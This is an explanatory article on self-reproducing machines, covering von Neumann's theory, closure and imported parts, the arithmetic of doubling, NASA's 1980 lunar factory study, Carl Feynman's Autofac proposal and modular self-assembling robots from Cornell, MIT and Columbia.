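# Self-Reproducing Robots and Fabricators: Could Machines That Copy Themselves Expand Industry Quickly?

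## What it means for a machine to reproduce itself

A self-reproducing system is a machine, or a set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself from specified inputs. Interest in such systems is largely economic. Equipment and workers together limit how fast an ordinary factory can make goods. If robots did the work, and the factory could also make more robots and factory equipment, it could use each addition to its capacity to expand further. Output could then double repeatedly without being limited by the supply of labour.

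The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first serious theory of self-reproducing machines in lectures in 1948 and 1949. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team worked on the engineering and drew up a plan for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that study and from a survey by Freitas and Merkle (2004), *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

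### Von Neumann's scheme

Many people have suspected that self-reproduction is paradoxical. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself. That description is part of the machine, so a complete one would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Gilbreath list this objection alongside another common one, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. According to this second argument, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line.

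A single design answers both objections. Von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a machine floating in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has a constructor, A, which can build any machine from a description; a copier, B, which can duplicate any description; and a controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order. It also carries a stored description of how to build A, B and C, in the form of a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Reproduction then runs as follows:

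1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape and assembles a new A, B and C from loose parts.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark without acting on it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate tape into the new machine.
4. The controller cuts the new machine loose. It now has everything the original had, and can begin at step 1.

The constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This stops the regress because the tape has to describe A, B and C but doesn't have to describe itself, since the copier makes the offspring's tape. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work, compares this to a Lego kit that can both follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

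Von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as X, so the argument is not circular. None of the three can reproduce alone. His 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), contain a variant in which the constructor uses up the tape as it builds. Burks pointed out that the copier must then produce three tapes to leave two complete machines, since the constructor consumes one.

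Von Neumann used a tape because it would be hard for a machine to inspect itself. A tape runs in a single line, but a machine's parts connect in all directions, so an inspector can easily lose track of which ones it has already listed. Self-inspection is still possible. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe schemes by a researcher named Laing in which a machine has two parts, each able to examine and rebuild the other.

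The scheme becomes useful to industry if the tape also describes another device, D, because the machine then makes a D every time it copies itself. A random change in the D section of the tape passes down to later generations, which still reproduce but make a different product. A change in the section for A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Biologists later found that cells work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. They compare the tape to DNA itself, which cells both translate and copy.

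Von Neumann thought that machines below some minimum level of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, but that machines above it don't have this limit. He had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was millions of parts if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds. He stressed that the number depends on how one defines a part.

This shows that a self-reproducing machine is logically possible, but not that anyone can build one. Von Neumann's first model leaves out force and energy, and it cannot repair itself. Most importantly, it assumes a supply of ready-made parts. He told his audience that by taking the parts for granted, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. Arguments about industrial growth are mostly about how those parts are made.

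### Assembly, replication, reproduction and manufacture

People often describe several different processes as machines making themselves. In self-assembly, independent units join into a larger structure without central control, as when molecules drifting in a liquid settle into a crystal. The resulting structure may be quite unlike anything that existed before, so self-assembly need not involve copying. In replication, an object makes an exact duplicate of itself. *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics* (Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk, 2002) distinguishes this from "reproduction," in which offspring differ from their parents through mutation or through the mixing of two parents' instructions.

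Replication and self-assembly can occur together or separately. In a simulation by Smith and colleagues, T-shaped particles drift in a virtual liquid, and a chain of them replicates by self-assembly, attracting loose particles and holding them in place until they link into a second chain. Von Neumann's machine replicates without self-assembly, because its controller directs every step.

Von Neumann wanted the definition to require heritable variation, partly to exclude crystals. A growing crystal makes more of itself, but nobody would say it reproduces. Engineers usually want faithful copies, with changes only where a designer chooses them. The NASA team expected people on Earth to improve or enlarge each new lunar factory by remote control. The term "self-reproducing system" therefore covers both exact and varied copies, and the difference matters only when someone proposes to let designs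 evolve or worries that they might.

Ordinary automated manufacturing is the process most easily mistaken for reproduction. Freitas and Zachary define production as turning useful inputs into useful outputs while the machine stays unchanged, which every working machine does. The difference between production and reproduction can be small. In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc started up a $38 million plant where robots made other robots, and where one or two shifts out of three ran with nobody present. The plant failed commercially, but in a 1998 successor a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots, and another part of the site assembles the larger ones automatically. Freitas and Merkle call these robots "effectively, self-replicating", provided they are given parts. A thousandfold increase in such robots would need a thousandfold increase in the supply of parts, which the assembling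 robots do nothing to increase.

A factory could reproduce as a whole even if none of its machines could copy itself, provided that its lathes and presses made parts for each other. It is therefore a mistake to look for reproduction only in a single machine.

### Closure, seed and vitamins

Von Neumann warned that anyone who counts overly complex components as elementary parts will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself, which is a worthless achievement.

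A claim of self-reproduction means little without a list of inputs. A wheeled robot with one arm can build a copy of itself by fitting together a few modules, if someone supplies these standard units with motors and electronics already inside. If the supplies are steel bar, copper wire and chips, the robot needs lathes, presses and winding machines, and a true copy has to include those too. If the input is raw rock, the system grows to the size of an industry. NASA's lunar design had robots to mine the soil and others to melt it into basalt paving, separate sectors for chemical processing, making parts and assembly, and a computer and a power plant. All of these systems could be called self-reproducing, but only the one that starts from rock could expand without other factories expanding too, and it is by far the hardest to build.

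Closure is how much of a system's own parts, materials, energy and information it can supply for itself. The NASA team asked whether a system can make every part it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Closing a gap usually takes many rounds of design, because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and the system may not be able to make some of those either.

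Complete closure of parts is possible on a large enough scale. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who observed that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, since otherwise the existing ones could not have been built. But people run those factories, so the example doesn't show whether machines could do this alone, or how small a closed system could be. Freitas and Merkle's other example, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, is weaker. Ford brought in ore, coal and rubber and sent out finished cars, which is nearly complete closure for making cars. To reproduce itself, the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces and presses.

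Vitamins are the parts that a self-reproducing system cannot make and must import, typically chips and other electronics. The name comes from human biology, because people reproduce but cannot make their own vitamin C. Studies of manufacturing in space have estimated attainable closure at 90–96%, leaving 4–10% to import, though they considered particular manufacturing tasks and not systems that reproduce. Friedman calculated that at 96% closure, a lunar project would have to launch only one twenty-fifth of the material. Chips are usually the first vitamin listed because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to one.

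Even if vitamins are a small percentage of each machine's mass, the total needed can become large. Suppose each copy of a 100-ton system needs 4 tons of vitamins. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies and use about 4,100 tons, and the eleventh doubling alone uses about 4,100 more. Vitamin suppliers must either expand at the same pace or have a lot of spare capacity.

A seed is the smallest set of equipment from which a self-reproducing system can start to grow. NASA's planners assumed a seed of 100 tons, which would land on the Moon and expand outwards from a circular platform. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they chose this figure partly because 100 tons, about the mass of four lunar landers, seemed a credible load for NASA to launch. It is therefore a poor guide to the smallest seed that would work. In general, a seed has to be larger if it starts from cruder inputs or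 receives fewer vitamins, the parts it can't make and must get from outside.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If every machine makes one copy in a time T, and each copy starts work as soon as it is complete, the number of machines doubles every T:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the number of machines at the start and N(t) the number after a time t. One machine becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, about a million after 20 and about a billion (1,073,741,824) after 30. Thirty doublings take 150 weeks, or about 2.9 years, if each takes five weeks, and 30 years if each takes a year. Starting with a thousand machines instead of one saves only ten doublings, and the remaining 20 still take almost two years at the faster rate and 20 years at the slower one.

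Real equipment seldom works at full rate on the day someone finishes it. Suppose that each copy needs as long to become productive as it took to build, and count the machines at the end of each copying period. Every machine from one period ago is still there. Every machine that existed two periods ago has had time to mature and has just finished a copy. Hence

N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2)

If each new machine waits one copying period before it starts copying, the number of machines grows from one as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Leonardo Fibonacci published this sequence in 1202 as a puzzle about breeding rabbits. The ratio between successive terms approaches 1.618, the positive solution of x² = x + 1, so the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.618, or about 1.44 copying periods. A copying time of five weeks gives a doubling time of about seven weeks, and a copying time of a year gives about 17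 months. The delay adds less than half a copying period to the doubling time because mature machines keep copying while the new ones wait.

In *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, the NASA engineers Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983) also found that the number of new machines in each period follows the Fibonacci sequence, but they started from a different assumption. Each of their machines starts copying itself at once, makes only two copies, one after the other, and then switches to making products. They set this limit because every further round of copying makes a defective machine more likely.

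Growth can also be faster than simple doubling. Freitas and Merkle consider a factory that puts each section of its offspring to work as soon as it is finished. In the limit, the population multiplies by e, about 2.72, in each copying period, as money does at 100% interest compounded continuously. The table compares the cases, each starting from one newly built machine.

| When a copy starts work | Growth per copying period | Doubling time (copying periods) | Machines after 20 periods | Periods to reach a billion |
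|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section by section, during construction | 2.72 | 0.69 | about 485 million | 21 |
| On completion | 2.00 | 1.00 | about 1.05 million | 30 |
| One period after completion | 1.62 | 1.44 | 10,946 | 44 |
| Two periods after completion | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1,278 | 56 |

Two forecasters who agree on how long a machine takes to build can therefore differ enormously on how many there will be, just because they disagree about installation and testing. Other work also slows copying, because a system that spends half its working hours making goods for sale takes twice as long to make each copy.

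Exponential growth also requires plentiful inputs, somewhere to put the waste, room to expand and machines that last long enough to reproduce, according to Freitas and Merkle. On flat ground, room runs out early. A factory surrounded by neighbours has nowhere to put another copy, so only those at the edge of the colony can add to it, and the total grows roughly with the square of time. Placing seed factories far apart postpones this. When a resource runs low, growth slows and the total levels off, forming an S-shaped curve.

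### The views and what divides them

The arithmetic is common ground. The dispute is over what sort of system could come near it, and how long T would be.

Some designers favour a small general-purpose fabricator, such as the proposed Autofac, that makes a wide range of parts on instruction, including most or all of its own. Others would build robots from standard modules, which makes copying quick, but the modules are harder to make and must come from elsewhere. A third group would let robot designs evolve, with variation and selection replacing some of the engineering. A fourth group considers the whole economy and sees no need for a compact machine, because the existing network of mines, mills and factories already makes nearly everything it consists of. They would automate the human work that the network still needs. Sceptics of all these approaches argue that the scarcest input limits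 the pace, so bottlenecks would keep growth slow however quickly robots could assemble one another.

Much of the disagreement is about closure, meaning how much of itself a system can make, from which inputs, and with how large a seed. Much of the rest is about speed. The benchmark for today's methods is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its net output in the right proportions. The effect of better technology on that rate is a separate and more speculative question. The answers also matter for politics. If two groups have the same doubling time and one starts one doubling earlier, it stays twice as large as the other for as long as both keep growing. When the doubling time is short, even a brief head start could decide who holds power. Another question is whether people could reliably stop machines that carry the instructions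 for making more of themselves.

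## The case for a small fabricator that copies itself

A well-equipped machine shop can make any mechanical part of its own machines, given steel, a machinist and enough time. People who think a self-reproducing system could be small take this to mean that much of the problem is already solved. The shop can't make its own electronics, but if it could buy them, and an AI could do the machinist's work, it could copy itself without anyone automating the rest of the economy.

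In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) proposes the Autofac, a small general-purpose fabricator for metal goods that could copy itself. Feynman accepts that the smallest technological system that can now reproduce itself is the entire economy. The Autofac can be small because it relies on inputs bought from that economy, which he tries to keep few and simple.

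### The Autofac

The Autofac is a metal shed about one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kg. Materials go in at the front door, and products and packaged waste come out at the back. Inside, a robot 30 cm tall, with two arms and a mobile base, works at a computer-controlled mill and lathe about a fifth of the usual size. The shed also holds a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, a press, machines for rolling sheet and drawing wire, and precision hand tools. Attachments wind motors, roll screw threads and grind ball bearings. Feynman includes these attachments because they save a lot of labour on parts that a machine shop needs in quantity.

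To make a copy, the Autofac takes in about 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It first builds a second shed against its own back door, so that the rain can't get in, and then spends about a month making and fitting the contents. Someone carries the new machine away, along with a can of metal scrap and used lubricant. One Autofac could make at least seven copies before it wore out. Errors might build up over the generations, because each Autofac uses its own tools to make the tools for its copy. To keep precision constant, every generation would have to use the methods machinists developed between 1750 and 1840 for making precise tools with less precise ones.

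A vision-language model, an AI that works with both images and text, would control the robot, mostly from a remote data centre. In August 2024 Feynman judged that such models could fold laundry or use simple tools, but were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise control. He would leave these to ordinary software. A calculator would do the arithmetic. A project-planning program would keep track of thousands of tasks, so that the model only had to choose the next one and add a repair task if something failed. Computer-aided manufacturing software would turn the design of a part into tool movements. The model would still have to clamp workpieces, notice faults and change plans, and these tasks are why machining is still a skilled job. It could learn from metalworking books, from thousands of hours of machinists' videos, and from people who describe their thoughts while operating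 the robot remotely. The remote operators would provide the best data but cost the most.

When the model got stuck, it would send a question to a person. The help each machine received would have to fall as fast as the number of machines grew, so every answer would have to be shared with all of them. Feynman isn't sure how this sharing would work. The requirement is strict, because if each of a billion Autofacs needed just ten minutes of a person's help per copy, providing it would take more than 800,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

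Between copies, the Autofac would earn money by making custom metal parts, which customers already order by sending design files to machine shops. This partly answers an objection from Freitas and Merkle, who thought that large self-reproducing machines made little commercial sense. They estimated that a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years, during which investors would have to pay skilled remote operators while having nothing to sell, and that the finished factory might be nearly obsolete. An Autofac with an AI operator would avoid most of the wages and could sell parts from the beginning. However, filling orders would take time away from copying, and Feynman concedes that the market for small custom parts is limited.

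### The five-week estimate

Feynman starts from the time a machinist would need to build another machine shop, and adjusts it for size, working hours and skill:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

He derives the first figure from the weights and prices of ordinary machine tools, subtracting the cost of the steel and treating the rest of the price as labour. This overstates the labour, since prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. A professional machinist gave him a similar figure, which he calls weak evidence. Freitas and Merkle also thought a machine shop might take months to a year to reproduce.

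Feynman's estimate of one year seems too short for two reasons. Factories make lathes in batches with specialised equipment, so a shop that makes one of everything will spend more hours on each. Feynman acknowledges that he may have overlooked some highly productive specialised machine. An ordinary machine shop also has no two-armed robot, so his estimate seems to leave out the work of building one to replace the machinist.

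The factor of 1/4 assumes continuous running. A machinist works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the Autofac would have to be working about 91% of the time. Freitas and Merkle surveyed the long history of unattended machining up to 2004. In 2002 Fanuc announced a cell that could machine parts unattended for 72 hours. Making one Autofac would take about 12 times as long and involve far more varied work than a production run. The American machine-tool maker Haas Automation ran a second machining shift with almost no people, but assembled its machines on a single staffed shift. Assembly that involved wiring, optics or sensors was still largely manual at the time. Robots have improved since, but the history suggests that an Autofac would lose more time assembling its parts than cutting them.

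The factor of 2 allows for clumsiness, and Feynman gives no calculation for it. A robot that took five times as long as a machinist, instead of twice as long, would need 13 weeks per copy.

### Why smaller machines would copy faster

The factor of 1/5 shortens the estimate more than any other, and it follows from geometry. Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of a machine by N and keeps the speed of its moving parts the same. An arm then travels 1/N as far, so each movement takes 1/N as long. The smaller tool makes a cut 1/N as deep and 1/N as wide, so it removes metal at 1/N² of the original rate. But the part contains only 1/N³ as much metal, so cutting also takes 1/N as long. Forces shrink in proportion to the cross-sections that bear them, so the machine bends by the same fraction of its size as before and keeps its relative accuracy.

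A shop at one-fifth scale handles 1/25 as much metal per hour as a full-sized one, but 125 small shops weigh the same as one large shop and together handle five times as much metal. They also use more power per kilogram. An Autofac draws 3 kW, or 60 watts per kilogram, while a full-sized shop working at the same cutting speeds would draw about 12 watts per kilogram.

So the fastest way to build large machines is to start with small ones. Feynman would do nearly all the copying at the smallest scale, and only at the end have the Autofacs build larger versions of themselves, which would build larger ones still. His father, the physicist Richard Feynman, had suggested a similar sequence in the opposite direction. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, people would remotely operate a machine shop to build a copy four times smaller, then use that copy to build the next, until the machines were microscopic.

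The argument would favour ever smaller machines if everything scaled this way, but some things don't. As machines shrink, electric motors weaken faster than their loads, so they take up a larger share of a small machine. Ovens lose heat through their surface, and a small oven has more surface for its volume. Carl Feynman chose one-fifth scale after considering such cases, and thinks neither changes the result much. He later acknowledged, in an exchange about the growth of automated economies, that construction costs scale as anything from N⁰ to N³, and called the result "a mess". The metal in a part scales with N³, its surface area with N², and the length of each movement with N, but the number of operations needed to make the part stays the same. Each machine also needs the same number of cameras and processors whatever its size, so 125 small shops need 125 sets where one large shop needs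 one.

As a fabricator gets smaller, the tasks that don't speed up soon take most of the total time. A machinist spends part of the year measuring, planning and finding out what went wrong. If half of the work takes as long at one-fifth scale as at full scale, the size factor becomes 1/2 + 1/10, or 3/5, and copying takes three times as long as it would if all the work sped up with size. A faster AI could reduce the thinking time, but that gain would come from better software rather than smaller machines.

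Freitas and Merkle compared copying time with mass for 126 species and nine actual or proposed artificial systems. Their trendline is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4), with t in seconds and M in kilograms. For a 50 kg machine this gives about 18 months, roughly 15 times Feynman's estimate. This is weak evidence against his estimate because nearly all the data are for living things. Freitas and Merkle expect copying time for machines to follow the cube root of mass, which agrees with Feynman's geometric argument. They also note that mass is only one influence on copying time. A small robot that assembles copies of itself from Lego is far faster than the trendline predicts because someone supplies it with finished parts.

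The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions. The last column allows 30 doublings, with every copy starting work as soon as it is complete.

| Change to Feynman's assumptions | Calculation (years) | Copying time | Time to a billion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| Copying time follows the fourth root of mass, as in living things | 1/3.3 × 1/4 × 2 | 8 weeks | 4.5 years |
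| Machine works half as many hours | 1/5 × 1/2 × 2 | 10 weeks | 6 years |
| Robot takes five times as long as a machinist | 1/5 × 1/4 × 5 | 13 weeks | 7.5 years |
| Half of the work takes as long at any size | 3/5 × 1/4 × 2 | 16 weeks | 9 years |
| Smaller size gives no gain | 1 × 1/4 × 2 | 26 weeks | 15 years |
| Half of the work takes as long at any size, and machine works half as many hours | 3/5 × 1/2 × 2 | 31 weeks | 18 years |

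Five weeks is therefore close to the best case for this design, and several months is easier to defend. A doubling time of several months would put the Autofac closer to the roughly one year that input-output estimates suggest for a fully automated economy using today's methods. Even at 31 weeks per copy, the number of machines would still grow about tenfold in two years.

### A billion machines on Baffin Island

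Feynman would put the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The island is larger than California, has about 15,000 inhabitants and is constantly windy. At first, people would supply the Autofac's electricity, steel and other parts. After a year there would be a thousand Autofacs, and they would start building windmills and a steel mill, though a workable steel mill would have to be far larger than an Autofac. After two more years there would be a billion Autofacs, each still needing about a kilogram of imported electronics and other non-steel parts.

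The doubling arithmetic is correct, since ten copying periods fit into a year and 30 doublings, or three years, turn one machine into about a billion. Wear makes little difference. If every machine stopped after seven copies, the growth factor per period would fall only from 2.00 to 1.99, because old machines are always a tiny minority. Delay matters much more. If each new Autofac spent one copying period on testing and setup, there would be about 1.3 million machines after three years, and the total would reach a billion after about 4.4 years.

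Electricity is a harder constraint. An Autofac drawing 3 kW uses about 2,600 kWh to make each copy, and a billion of them draw 3 TW. The world generates a little over 30,000 TWh a year, or about 3.5 TW on average, so the island would need roughly 85% as much electricity as the whole world now generates. Half of that supply would have to be added in the last five weeks, when the number of Autofacs doubled for the final time.

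The island might not have enough wind. Feynman sets aside 400,000 square kilometres, which he thinks is enough for more than a billion machines with properly spaced windmills. A billion Autofacs would have 400 square metres each, and their windmills would have to extract 7.5 watts per square metre. Wind farms on land usually average 2 watts per square metre or less. At 2 watts, the area would supply 0.8 TW, enough for about 270 million Autofacs. That is a large shortfall, but the colony would reach 270 million only ten weeks before it was due to reach a billion.

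Feynman also overestimated how quickly a windmill's output rises with its height. He wrote that it rises with the fifth power of height, so a group of Autofacs should build one giant windmill to share. The correct exponent is about 2.4. The area the blades sweep rises with the square of the height. Wind speed rises roughly with the seventh root of height, and output depends on the cube of wind speed, which adds another 3/7. A windmill twice as tall therefore produces about 5.4 times as much power, where Feynman's rule would give 32, and it needs about eight times as much material if its proportions stay the same. Real turbines have grown without using quite that much, partly because of stronger materials, but a single giant windmill is no longer an obvious choice. The colony could use many smaller ones instead, so the error doesn't defeat the plan.

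According to Feynman, a billion Autofacs would amount to about a third of the Earth's industrial capacity. This is roughly right for steel by weight. Each machine would take in 60 kg every five weeks, or about 600 kg a year, so a billion would take in about 600 million tonnes. The world produces about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. But industry also makes chips, chemicals, plastics and medicines, and Feynman claims only that his machines could make things that can be built out of steel.

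### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's 1980 study considered a system that would depend far less on an existing economy. Its main supporter was Robert Frosch, then head of the agency. In a 1979 speech that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he said that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could reproduce for 20 years and then make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. That year, a NASA working group calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, and that self-reproducing machinery would need less than 20. The leaders of the 1980 summer study still meant to avoid self-reproduction, which they considered controversial. Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that the study include it, and four participants left another team to work on it.

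Freitas and Gilbreath describe two main designs. In the first, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, a factory builds complete copies of itself. One section refines lunar soil into metal bars and sheets, another makes parts, and mobile constructors assemble the parts into new factories nearby. Each factory makes three copies and then switches to other products, which gives 40 factories after three generations. The designers thought the design might need gigawatts of power.

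The second design, by Freitas, starts with a 100-ton seed. The seed takes a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Besides growing, it can build new seeds for other sites. The solar roof weighs 22 tons and the robots that pave the ground weigh 12. The largest uncertainty is the mass of the chemical plant that extracts elements from the soil, estimated at 15 to 76 tons. Estimates for the whole seed range from 63 to 146 tons in mass and from 0.47 to 11.5 MW in power, with a nominal power of 1.7 MW.

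The team assumed a copying time of one year and a seed of 100 tons, so NASA's figure does not independently support a doubling time of one year. The team then estimated how much equipment would be needed to make 100 tons of such machinery in a working year. The range included 100 tons, so Freitas and Gilbreath considered the idea "at least tentatively demonstrated", though they called the numbers crude. On the high estimate, a 100-ton seed would need almost a year and a half of working time to copy itself. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night.

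The table also contains two forecasts. If each factory works only on its own copy, ten working years give 512 factories making 51,200 tons a year. If all the factories cooperate on each new one, so that it starts work sooner, the same period gives 12,367 factories making 1.24 million tons a year. The figure in the study's text of a million tons a year after ten years comes from the second forecast.

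The team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still supply some of the information and control. According to Freitas and Merkle, the seed included a chip plant of about seven tons. To make complete closure possible, the designers avoided rare elements. Freitas and Gilbreath gives a calculation that a factory built from the 18 elements in the team's design would have to process 45 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory, while one built from the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses would need almost 3,000 kg. In both cases, 14 kg or less was enough for 90% closure, so the team suggested that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper.

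Starting from soil also takes more energy. The lunar seed uses 1.7 MW for a working year, or about 150 kWh for each kilogram it reproduces. The Autofac would use about 52 kWh per kilogram, but its steel arrives already refined and partly cast to shape.

Freitas and Gilbreath recommended that NASA start on the ground, in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could also reproduce. In the second, the robot would also assemble other products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth, only natural minerals and soil. The Autofac corresponds roughly to the third phase, with the electronics supplied. The team expected that phase to be much harder than the first two because it is the first in which closure of parts becomes a problem.

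The NASA leadership that took over in 1981 chose not to fund the plan. Freitas and Merkle recount that von Tiesenhausen proposed a further study to NASA, apparently without result, and that the roboticist Charles Rosen failed to get money from the National Science Foundation. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he was still interested but knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

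## The case for building robots from standard modules

In the first phase of NASA's plan, a robot only had to assemble a copy of itself from parts that people supplied. Some engineers think the way forward is to choose parts that make this assembly very easy. An Autofac would have to cut many different parts to shape and fit them together. A robot made of modules, such as cubes or struts, could pick up a module, put it in place, connect it, and repeat until the copy was complete.

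### How modules make assembly easier

Assembly is hard for robots partly because parts differ and small errors add up. When a machine bends a long wire into shape, a slight error near one end puts the other end far out of place. Lego avoids this problem because the factory moulds each brick precisely and the brick lines itself up with the ones below, so a child can build an accurate wall.

*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to robots. The blocks are open lattices with cells 65 mm across. Their shape guides each block into position even if the robot is off by about half a cell, or 3 cm, and a snap-fit then locks it. The robot moves over the structure like an inchworm and only has to carry blocks and lower them roughly into place. Because every block lines up with its neighbours, an error at one joint doesn't carry over to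 the next.

The same kit of modules can also supply both the robots and the structures they build. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much faster construction could be if robots first built more robots. Suppose a robot builds a solid cube, 64 blocks on each side, and fetches every block from one corner. It has to place 262,144 blocks and walk about 51 million block-lengths. Doubling the side of the cube multiplies the walking by about 16, because there are eight times as many blocks and each trip is twice as long. If the robot first assembles 63 others, each has to walk only about 800,000 block-lengths, provided they don't get in each other's way. Robots twice the size would help further, because each could carry eight blocks per trip. With both copying and enlargement, the building time grows with the square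 of the cube's side instead of the fourth power.

The gain per robot is smaller than this suggests. When the group simulated building a cone, the best mixtures of robots did 9–80% more work per robot than a single assembler. Larger teams always finished sooner, but each extra robot contributed less. After finishing, the robots could take one another apart and leave the modules for another use. A builder with a large stock of modules could therefore expand or shrink a workforce quickly, even if the stock never grew.

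A structure's shape can also limit how fast it grows. In *On the Exponential Growth of Geometric Shapes*, Almalki, Gupta and Michail (2023) consider imaginary modules that create new modules beside themselves on command. A straight chain can double in length at every step, so a single module can become a chain of 1,024 in ten steps. In the simplest version of their model, a branching shape needs at least as many steps as its most crooked branch has bends, and the modules must also prevent branches from colliding as they grow.

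### Molecubes

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) reported the best-known demonstration, which came from Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University. The robot was a stack of cubes called Molecubes, each about 10 cm on a side. Each cube was cut diagonally into halves, and a motor swivelled one half against the other so that a stack could bend over and lift things. Electromagnets on the faces gripped and released other cubes. Every cube contained a microprocessor with the complete program for copying.

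A stack of four cubes began copying itself by bending over and setting its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then fetched new ones from two feeding points and added them to the copy. The parent couldn't reach over a stack as tall as itself, so the copy helped by standing up. Copying took about two and a half minutes. A three-cube robot also copied itself. People made the cubes and restocked the feeding points, and the table supplied the power. Nobody had to steer the robot, because each new cube appeared in a known place.

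If each robot copied itself every two and a half minutes, 30 doublings would take 75 minutes and turn one robot into a billion. This would take more than four billion cubes, half of them in the last two and a half minutes. The copying time therefore measures how quickly the robot can assemble cubes, but it is almost no help in estimating how fast such robots could multiply.

In a 2005 Cornell news release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce*, Lipson described self-replication as a continuum, on which a machine's position depends partly on its surroundings. He envisioned using it for repair, so that a robot on Mars could carry spare modules and replace its own broken ones. He told Live Science, in *New Robots Clone Themselves*, that robots with more cubes would be difficult to make in practice.

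### MIT's self-replicating assemblers

Neil Gershenfeld's group at MIT wanted robots that could build both useful structures and other robots. The 2022 design by Abdel-Rahman and colleagues used open frames of circuit board, each about 10 cm across and 65 g in weight, which carried power and data between them. The group built a robot from these frames, but showed it copying itself only in simulation. The magnetic joints between frames were too weak for one real robot to assemble another.

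In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnetic joints with solder and had a real robot assemble a second one. Each robot is a chain of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person placed the modules one at a time at a feeding point, and the robot swung round, grabbed each one and stacked it. Small heaters in the new robot then melted the solder at each joint, which took about six minutes to flow and cool. At that rate, a robot's seven joints would take about 42 minutes. When the next position was out of the parent's reach, the unfinished robot bent to bring it within reach. A person also had to wire the new robot to a power supply, and a central computer planned the movements.

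The two robots then built a short beam together, strong enough for one of them to stand on. They made it from simpler blocks with no electronics, so the kit included different kinds of compatible modules. A cube of 27 aluminium blocks withstood about 4,600 newtons, the weight of roughly 470 kg. The joints were the weak point, since a single plastic block held 211 newtons when pulled, but two clipped together held only 83.

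The robot also couldn't detect when a step had failed. It failed 7.1% of the time when the researchers walked it back and forth along a beam. If that figure applies to each step, the robot has slightly less than an even chance of taking ten steps without a failure. Self-aligning parts can correct a small error in position, but they can't help if the robot misses its footing and doesn't detect the error. The researchers suggest adding a simple contact switch, which might be enough to fix this.

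### Robot metabolism and Robotic Budding

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by absorbing loose modules (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Under their rules, a growing robot may get active physical help only from robots made of the same parts, and people may supply only energy and modules. Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280 g bar that extends from 28 cm to 43 cm. The magnets at its ends turn freely, so links can join at many angles without careful alignment.

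Six loose links joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, then into a larger flat shape that folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. In another test, a robot dropped a link that simulated a dead one and replaced it with another link it found. An operator controlled all of this from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a preset sequence of movements.

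The rules exclude active help but allow the surroundings to be arranged to help. To fold up, the flat shape had to crawl off a ledge and lean against a weighted cylinder the researchers had placed there. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls, and the sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded. The ledge and cylinder did much the same job as the fixtures that hold parts in position in an ordinary factory.

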